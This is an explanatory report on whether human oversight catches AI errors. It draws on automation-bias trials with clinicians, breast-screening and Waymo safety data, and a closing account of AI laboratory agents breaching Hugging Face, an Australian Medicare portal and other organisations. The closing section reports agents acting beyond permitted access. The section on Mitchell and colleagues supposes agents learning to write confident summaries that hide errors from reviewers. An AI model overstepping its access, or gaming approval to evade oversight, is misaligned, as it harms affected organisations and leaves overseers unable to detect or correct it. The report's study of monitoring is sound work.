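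The analysis is evidence against adding human review as a general way to improve a system that already outperforms the reviewers. If the refund agent handles ordinary refunds better than staff do, asking staff to approve each one will probably make the results worse.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical trials come closer to measuring d because researchers can plant errors and see who follows them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

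Doctors offered sound AI advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a confidence interval of 8 to 20. If the entire gap came from the three cases with flawed advice, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those cases. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

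This is good evidence that training and voluntary use don't protect doctors from wrong advice. It is weaker evidence that the advice made them perform worse than they would have alone, because the comparison group received correct advice rather than none. Part of the gap between the groups may come from correct advice helping the comparison group.

A study of mammograms avoids this problem by using cases with known answers and comparing each reader's accuracy when the AI's suggestions were right and when they were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the study, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

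| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The suggestions did not come from a real AI product, so the study measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine. The suggestions were wrong 30 per cent of the time, far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

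In both of those studies, researchers chose the errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) instead used mistakes that GPT-4 made by itself. It gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, either without AI advice or with it in one of three formats. The ranges below depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

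| Format of the advice | Accuracy compared with no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| A ranked list of five | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

When GPT-4's diagnoses came with step-by-step reasoning, radiologists departed from the wrong ones about 70 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases in this format, so if every departure had led to the correct diagnosis, the radiologists would have been right in at least about 87 per cent. But Spitzer and colleagues report that the model alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so many of the departures must have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

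So d has to count the errors that people correct, which can be far fewer than the errors they notice. If a refund is about to go to a stranger's account, noticing the error is nearly enough, because the reviewer only has to refuse the refund. But a doctor who rejects a diagnosis still has to find a better one.

### Overseers of discriminatory advice

Discrimination is harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis because it may not show in any single case. A recruiter who sees the AI recommend one man over one woman can't tell from that alone whether the system is biased. Yet preventing discrimination is one of the main reasons European law requires human oversight.

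Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with about 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that was either fair or biased. They followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether the system was fair or biased. Fair recommendations reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not remove it. A summary by the EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the same research centre, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

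These overseers didn't approve the advice automatically, since they rejected 45 per cent of it, but they failed to reject it more often when the system was biased. If someone overrides wrong and right recommendations at the same rate, d equals f and the break-even point is 50 per cent, so the overseer improves the results only if the system is wrong more often than it is right. This only approximates what happened in the experiment, because the published figures compare whole systems and don't give d and f for individual recommendations.

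In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. This suggests that closer attention wouldn't solve the problem, because a recruiter who doesn't regard a biased recommendation as an error has no reason to correct it. The retailer might find group-level discrimination sooner by comparing refusal rates across groups each month than by asking reviewers to look for it one refund at a time.

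### Why people miss errors

Automation bias is strongest when checking takes effort and the output looks finished. People also anchor on the first answer they see. A reviewer who reads "refund approved: item faulty" before reading the chat tends to look for signs that the item was faulty.

Programmers who supervise coding agents take similar shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers, who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They became so distant from the code that they found even simple problems hard to fix. People keep using these shortcuts because they usually save time without causing harm. But an agent can depart from its plan, and code can pass all its tests and still fail in a case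 that nobody tested.

Reviewers also become less attentive when failures are rare. At the retailer's limit of one misdirected refund in 1,000, someone who spends 90 seconds on each refund will work for an average of 25 hours between these errors. During that time, every approval is right and careful reading seems wasted. A short experiment in which a third or half of the cases are wrong will probably overstate how often reviewers catch an error after so many hours without one.

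*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes why people struggle to oversee automation in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to do the remaining tasks and watch the machine. But Bainbridge pointed to research showing that even a motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators who seldom run the process by hand also lose the skill to do so, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators.

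The joint error formula shows why a better agent can make this worse. As the agent improves, its error rate, e, falls. If reviewers then become less attentive, the share of errors they catch, d, also falls, which raises the break-even point. If e falls from 4 to 2 per cent while d falls from 60 to 30 per cent, the break-even point rises from 3.2 to 6.3 per cent. The retailer's error rate then goes from slightly above the break-even point to far below it.

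Evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared procedures done without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones.

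If the AI caused the fall, doctors had come to depend on it within a few months. But the study was observational and compared two periods, with no group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in patients or workload could account for some or all of the difference. The study also measured how well doctors work when the AI is switched off. Finding out whether they had become worse at noticing its mistakes would require a different test.

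### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

In an August 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues draw on these findings to make the stronger claim that overseeing AI agents degrades the abilities that oversight requires. Two of the three are researchers at Hugging Face, and the third is at the research institute Data & Society. They want developers and employers to treat an overseer's need for attention, judgment and practice as seriously as the agent's capability.

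Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could feed back into the agent. Developers often train and evaluate agents on user signals, including approvals. Suppose the retailer's reviewers approve 97 per cent of refunds that come with a short, confident summary and 93 per cent of those with a long, qualified one. An agent trained to win approval would learn to write short, confident summaries, even if no developer intended this. Such summaries make errors harder to see, and the approval rate would rise further. The mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and have not measured it in a deployed agent.

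One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as users did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions in quick succession and asks the person to authorise them. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for users to catch up. The reply is persuasive about the workload but less so about the long-term damage. Much of their evidence for damage comes from self-reports and from people who used AI to do their own work, including an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. These people may well differ from trained staff whose whole job is to check.

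Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that someone has to be alert enough to use them. Even with better tools, reviewers may be tired and need a break, or have to meet a manager's quota of 300 approvals a day.

The last objection is that well-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has yet demonstrated such agents, that current rules require oversight, and that training on human ratings can't correct for raters who have stopped paying attention. These points are true, but a weaker version of the objection still holds. Routine review does more harm than good once an agent's error rate falls below the break-even point, even if the agent isn't perfect. Keeping reviewers alert would lower that point without removing it, so an improving agent is a reason to move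 people from routine approvals to the few cases where an error would be severe.

### Remedies for inattention

A randomised trial supports warning overseers about particular cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias* tested such warnings on 72 doctors, all trained in AI, who diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the cases contained deliberate, serious errors.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, half of the doctors saw the model's benchmark accuracy alongside its advice, plus a traffic light and a numerical rating for each case. Three other language models supplied the ratings. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. Some doctors may also have followed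 the light without thinking harder, which would work only if the other three models detected the error.

The evidence that explanations help is mixed. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that they made no significant difference to the combined performance of humans and AI. In the radiology experiment, step-by-step reasoning produced the best results, and Spitzer and colleagues credit it with helping doctors judge whether the advice was right. Their figures only partly support this, since radiologists given the reasoning followed right diagnoses more often than those given a bare answer, but followed wrong ones about as often. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all the formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

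Explanations may work better when people find out afterwards whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had given participants such feedback. With explanations but no feedback, human–AI combinations scored 0.31 below the better of the two alone. With both, they scored 0.30 above, although that estimate rests on 24 results and could be due to chance. These figures also compare different studies, none of which varied feedback at random. However, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

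The retailer could try giving reviewers feedback with little extra work. Staff already grade a sample of chats, so a supervisor could show reviewers each morning which of the previous day's decisions were wrong.

**Judging before seeing the output** is meant to prevent anchoring. The reviewer reads the chat and records a decision before seeing the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, along with planted errors and rotation, based on earlier research, but they report no trial results for any of the three with AI agents. They also cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Judging first may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came before the doctor had formed a view, but barely helped when they came after. A company that uses this method should therefore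 measure f as well as d.

**Planted errors**, which the retailer already uses to measure its reviewers' catch rate, may also help them stay attentive. With one faulty refund in 100, a reviewer sees a fault about every two and a half hours instead of every 25 hours. A reviewer who misses a planted error can be given a break or retraining. But reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could turn such monitoring into workplace surveillance.

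Rotation addresses both fatigue and loss of skill. The retailer could limit reviewing to an hour at a time and have each reviewer spend one day a week handling refund requests without the agent, though the company would then save less labour than it hoped. Anthropic's testers refused less often as requests accumulated, which makes shorter sessions worth trying but doesn't show that a break would restore their attention.

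There is plenty of design advice for **better interfaces**. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in computer science and psychology to check an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or the system's known weaknesses, and asked for a clear role, insight into how the system reached its grades, and contact with other overseers. The study did not test whether designs based on these preferences help overseers catch more errors.

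### Legitimacy and blame

Weak oversight can do harm beyond letting errors through. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't perform the functions the policies assign to them. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems. For example, an agency that wants to use a questionable algorithm to assess benefit claims can answer critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The debate then moves to that official's role, and the agency doesn't have to justify using the algorithm.

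The strength of this argument depends on what an agency would do without the rule. If it would have dropped the algorithm, the rule has done harm. If it would have run the algorithm with nobody checking, even a weak check might help some claimants. Oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine describes British child welfare experts who corrected mistaken algorithmic advice. Green's proposal allows for such cases by letting an agency rely on human oversight if it first produces evidence that the oversight works and then submits the system to public review.

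In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the blame falls on the nearest human, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had shaped their skills and situation.

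The refund reviewer could end up in the same position. After a large fraud, the retailer's log would show who approved each payment, but not that the approval was the reviewer's 240th that day or that a manager had chosen the length of the queue. Elish's argument still allows that overseers can be at fault, as when a reviewer approves everything unread. But the company can't use the log to tell that reviewer from one who worked carefully and still missed four errors in ten, unless it has measured how many errors a careful person misses under those conditions.

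### Testing the overseer

The practical response to Green and Elish is to treat oversight as a component with its own error rate and test it before relying on it. Walter (2023) argues in a policy brief that people should oversee AI only where there is proof that they prevent harmful outcomes in that particular case. Microsoft's 2022 standard already required its teams to test overseers in realistic conditions. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists three assumptions that organisations wrongly make about human operators: that they know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions. A test can check the first two fairly directly.

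The retailer would need a large test to tell whether review helps. Suppose a supervisor plants 50 faulty refunds and reviewers catch 30, while they wrongly refuse 20 of 1,000 sound ones. The best estimates of d and f are then 60 and 2 per cent, but the true d could plausibly lie between 46 and 72 per cent, and the true f between 1.3 and 3.1 per cent. At the extremes of both ranges, the break-even point could be as low as 1.8 per cent or as high as 6.3 per cent, so the retailer wouldn't know whether review helps when the agent errs at 4 per cent. With 500 planted errors and 10,000 sound refunds, the break-even range would narrow to between 2.6 and 4.0 per cent. At five planted errors a week, collecting 500 would take almost two years.

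A small team can get a useful answer sooner if it tests for severe errors separately. If reviewers catch only 10 of 50 planted payments to strangers, that result is enough to show that they are not an adequate safeguard. The test should run unannounced during ordinary shifts, with planted errors as rare as is practical, because reviewers will do better when they are fresh and know they are being tested. It also has to be repeated when the agent changes, since a new version may make errors that reviewers haven't learned to recognise.

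If the reviewers miss too many errors, the retailer can shorten the queue, give them better information or replace some reviews with automatic limits on payments to recently changed accounts. If none of these raises the catch rate enough, the retailer can stop the agent from issuing that kind of refund.

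## Results from systems in service

Tests with planted errors measure how often a reviewer catches a mistake, but customers experience the combined result of the machine, the people watching it and the procedures that connect them. Few organisations have measured this against an outcome people care about. Some of the best evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden and driverless taxis in the United States. The public record on the general-purpose agents that AI laboratories run consists mostly of incidents.

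### A randomised trial of breast screening

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could reduce that work without missing more cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the standard group 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

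The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Because a radiologist read every examination, the AI never cleared a woman by itself. The software also marked suspicious areas on the image for the radiologists, according to Lund University, whose researchers took part in the trial.

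Using AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, according to an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Reading every woman's examination in the AI group twice would have required about 106,000 readings. A 44 per cent cut leaves about 59,000, which implies that only about one examination in eight went to a second reader.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
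|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was interval cancers, which screening doesn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. Before looking at the results, the researchers decided that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 per cent above the standard one. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading met the criterion, though the upper end of the interval was close to the limit. The trial doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, because the rates correspond to about 82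 cancers with AI-supported reading and 93 with standard reading, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers presented it only as evidence that detection had not declined. The false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups.

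How much the extra detections helped women is less clear. Screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening round would probably have found some of the other 64 or so anyway, in which case those women got treatment earlier. Others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. The European panel favours the more hopeful explanation because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. However, slow-growing cancers also tend to be small and confined, so these features don't settle the question. Results from later rounds could help answer it, since earlier detection should leave fewer cancers for the next screening to find.

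The same uncertainty affects sensitivity, because detecting more cancers raises it even if those cancers would never have caused harm. If the AI group had the same rate of interval cancers as the standard group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78 per cent, so about two-thirds of the improvement comes from the additional cancers found at screening.

### Why the trial could give a clear answer

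Most organisations that deploy AI could not run a trial this well controlled. Swedish screening already had an established method, double reading, for the researchers to use as a comparison. Each woman was a separate case, so they could assign women at random. Unlike many wrongly refused refunds, a missed cancer usually comes to light later, even if neither the radiologist nor the software noticed anything at the time.

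The trial also tested the whole arrangement, so it measured the final error rate in the joint error formula without separating the errors that radiologists caught from those they added. Anyone deciding whether to adopt the arrangement needs that rate most. The trial's result is compatible with the experiment in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions on mammograms, because 30 per cent of all the suggestions in that experiment were wrong. Radiologists who are just as easily misled can still do better overall with software that is wrong much less often.

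The result applies to version 1.7 of Transpara, the software that the trial used. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Of the cancers that screening had found, 93.5 per cent scored 10 with the newer version, against 87.1 per cent with the older one. A hospital that updates the software but keeps the rule about second readers will therefore change which women have their mammograms read by two radiologists. With either version, more than half of the interval cancers scored below 10, so the MASAI rule would have given those women only one reader.

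The retailer could run a small version of the same trial by randomly assigning half its customers to the agent with human review and half to staff alone, then counting the refunds that customers or banks dispute within 60 days. It would have to keep the model, instructions and review rules unchanged throughout the trial, which few companies like to do for that long.

### Waymo's crashes per mile

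Nobody assigns passengers at random to robotaxis and human drivers, so researchers compare crash rates. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver on board. Waymo publishes their crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers on similar streets in the same areas:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
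|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The serious-injury figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. With so few crashes, the long-run average for that distance could plausibly be as high as nine, still about 85 per cent below the benchmark.

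The figures come from Waymo, which has an obvious interest in them, but anyone can check them. The crash counts come from reports that US law requires, and Waymo publishes its mileage for download. Journals have peer-reviewed the method, most recently in a 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues that covered 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises the results, including 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The update covering later miles uses the same method, but no journal has reviewed it.

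In an independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. In four cities, they had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile of the kind a person would typically report to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). This reduction is smaller than Waymo's figure but doesn't contradict it, because the IIHS also counted crashes that damaged cars but hurt nobody.

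Many of the remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. Waymo counts 88 of them, against 169 expected from the benchmark, a much smaller reduction than the 96 per cent for crashes at intersections. The driverless car is probably the one in front in most of these collisions. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined driverless cars from all US operators and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, they hit the car ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. The benchmark ratio for human drivers is one to one. The paper is a preprint by a single researcher, but this result relies on official crash records and barely changed when Jang varied the definitions. The result does not show whether abrupt braking by driverless cars causes some of the collisions from behind.

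### Which human drivers?

The size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends partly on the local human benchmark. Waymo's rate of crashes with any injury is fairly similar from city to city, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate in Los Angeles is 65 per cent below the local benchmark and 87 per cent below San Francisco's. Waymo adjusts for location by weighting the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

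The comparison also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. That estimate is national and may not fit every city. Without the correction, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower, rather than 82 per cent.

A subtler problem is that a robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 66 per cent of those involving human drivers, 28 per cent of the driverless ones, and 44 per cent of the driverless ones with a passenger on board. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the difference between human-driven and driverless crashes. These percentages measure how severe crashes are, not how often they happen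 per mile. Waymo's best reply is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which they deploy are also down by 82 per cent.

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Careful, sober drivers would be a harder benchmark to beat, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Insurance data allow a partial check. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo found that in 25 million miles of driving, Waymo's robotaxis had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models. Newer cars therefore account for little of the gap.

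Robotaxis mostly replace taxi and ride-hailing drivers, so a comparison with those drivers would be the most relevant one. Impact NYC, an organisation that attempted this comparison, concluded that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but more serious or fatal ones. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says the finding is wrong. There is reason to doubt it, because Waymo lists no driverless miles in New York and benchmark rates for serious crashes differ fourfold between Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo says it has not made the comparison because no public source records both crashes and mileage for professional drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

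It is not yet known whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and publishes no separate comparison, because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful one. This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's estimate that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

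Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for robotaxi companies other than Waymo. These companies have to report crashes, but they don't publish their mileage as Waymo does, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). IIHS president David Harkey said current data collection isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

### What the remote staff contribute

Waymo's crash record measures the cars together with the people who help them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for about every 43 cars. The staff don't watch the cars continuously, and a car may reject the advice it requests.

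Companies don't disclose how often remote staff help their cars, so the effect of this help on safety is unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the senator asked, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, refused to give the figure. If a car gets help once in 10,000 miles, the staff can't have much influence on the crash rate, but if it gets help every ten miles, they may be essential to keeping it low.

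In one published case, a person's wrong answer led an automated car to reverse a correct decision. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent the query "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

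The companies had assured Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car didn't. His office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. Waymo says the typical one-way delay is 0.15 seconds for its American centres and 0.25 seconds for those abroad. Delays of that length could be dangerous if someone were steering the car remotely, but they seem unlikely to explain a wrong answer about a stationary bus.

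Five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was stopped, so human drivers appear to have done no better. Comparing the car with its human adviser is more useful, because the car was cautious enough to stop and ask, and the adviser's answer overrode that caution. One case can't show how often that happens, or how often a remote agent has prevented a car from doing something dangerous.

Remote staff also respond after crashes. In January a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, braked but still hit a child near an elementary school, causing minor injuries. A remote agent called emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road, according to the NTSB. The agent's work began after the impact because the car had only moments to brake.

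### School buses and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they repeatedly passed stopped school buses, much as the refund agent met its criterion while paying out forbidden refunds. Passing a stopped school bus is illegal because a child may be about to cross. If no child crosses, there is no crash, so the violation doesn't change the injury rate.

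The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2025. Waymo updated its software on 17 November and said it believed the cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In December, Waymo issued a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which for software means an update.

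The repair doesn't seem to have been enough. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. If so, the later changes may have worked, although a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

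The district had asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating when it has documented proof that its cars are breaking traffic law. Waymo could argue that its cars injure fewer people per mile, so taking them off the road for part of each day would put more people in riskier cars. That argument would be strong against a long suspension of the whole service but weaker against a pause of a few hours a day around schools, particularly after the first repair had failed. Koopman also notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars.

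Some of Waymo's problems in November 2026 occurred on freeways, which its crash comparison leaves out because its cars have driven too few miles on them. California's motor vehicle department barred the robotaxis from the state's freeways after several drove into active construction zones, and Waymo then suspended freeway service nationwide. On 19 November it filed two recalls. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that one concerns cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on the repair. The other recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already finished the update for that problem on 6 November. Rivers (2026) reports in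 *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so they can all share a fault and a single update can repair them all. The quality of the repair and of the test that follows it is therefore very important. In the school bus case, people outside the company supplied much of the evidence that the repair had failed. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, and the district reported what it found.

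### AI laboratories' own agents

A general-purpose agent may do tasks as different as writing software and searching for security flaws, so there is no single outcome to count, as there is with cancers or crashes, and no established human rate for comparison. In 2026, the clearest public evidence of how well laboratories oversee their own agents came from incidents in which agents reached other people's systems.

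The dates are useful because they show whether anyone could have stepped in soon enough:

| Event | Began | Noticed | Halted | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | April, for the earliest | By 30 July | By the end of August, Anthropic had halted its external cyber evaluations | 30 July |
| OpenAI incident involving the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | OpenAI didn't know of it in time to intervene | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September |
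| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | By Hugging Face, no later than 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | The attack ended on 13 July; OpenAI began revoking credentials on 19 July | By Hugging Face on 16 July; by OpenAI on 21 July |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to recognise that its own agents were responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced it. On 19 July, OpenAI was investigating suspicious activity on its own systems, and the next day it asked Hugging Face for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two investigations concerned the same attack.

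The agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator access to several Hugging Face clusters. To prevent this, an overseer at OpenAI would have had to notice, understand and stop the activity within that time. Hugging Face contained the attack before OpenAI knew it was the source. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had announced the intrusion and notified law enforcement without knowing who was behind it.

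The nine days may understate the delay. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI conceded in its report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Knight Capital's unread e-mails were a similar case. OpenAI was writing with hindsight, though, and the signals may have been hard to pick out among many harmless ones at the time.

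The Medicare incident went unnoticed for longer. OpenAI learned of it at least six weeks after it happened, and 84 days passed before it told the Australian government. The incidents at Anthropic happened at least three months before the company disclosed them. A reviewer's speed is hardly relevant in these cases, because detection, the first stage of the time budget, took weeks or months.

The dates also don't show whether anyone stopped an attack. One that ends on 13 July may have ended because the agents had finished. A company that discloses an incident on the day it finds it will also have a better-looking record than one that spends two weeks establishing the facts, although the second company's account may be more accurate.

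### What the companies changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. OpenAI said in August that it had suspended part of its model training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, after a further incident in a training run, OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause covering tool use by its most capable models. It also shelved a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, that month.

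A pause limits harm only while it lasts, so OpenAI also changed its monitoring to make the agents safer when work resumes. CyberScoop reports that the company will restrict network access during testing, isolate risky projects and monitor its models' reasoning more closely. Staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem being detected, and work will pause automatically if they don't resolve it.

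The automatic pause is probably the most valuable of these changes, since it is a fallback that doesn't depend on anyone being awake. The 30-minute limit would have left plenty of time to act in an attack that took most of a day, but it applies only after the monitoring has detected something. Even if OpenAI had promised 30-minute alerts in June, staff would not have been alerted to the Medicare incident until August if detection had still taken that long.

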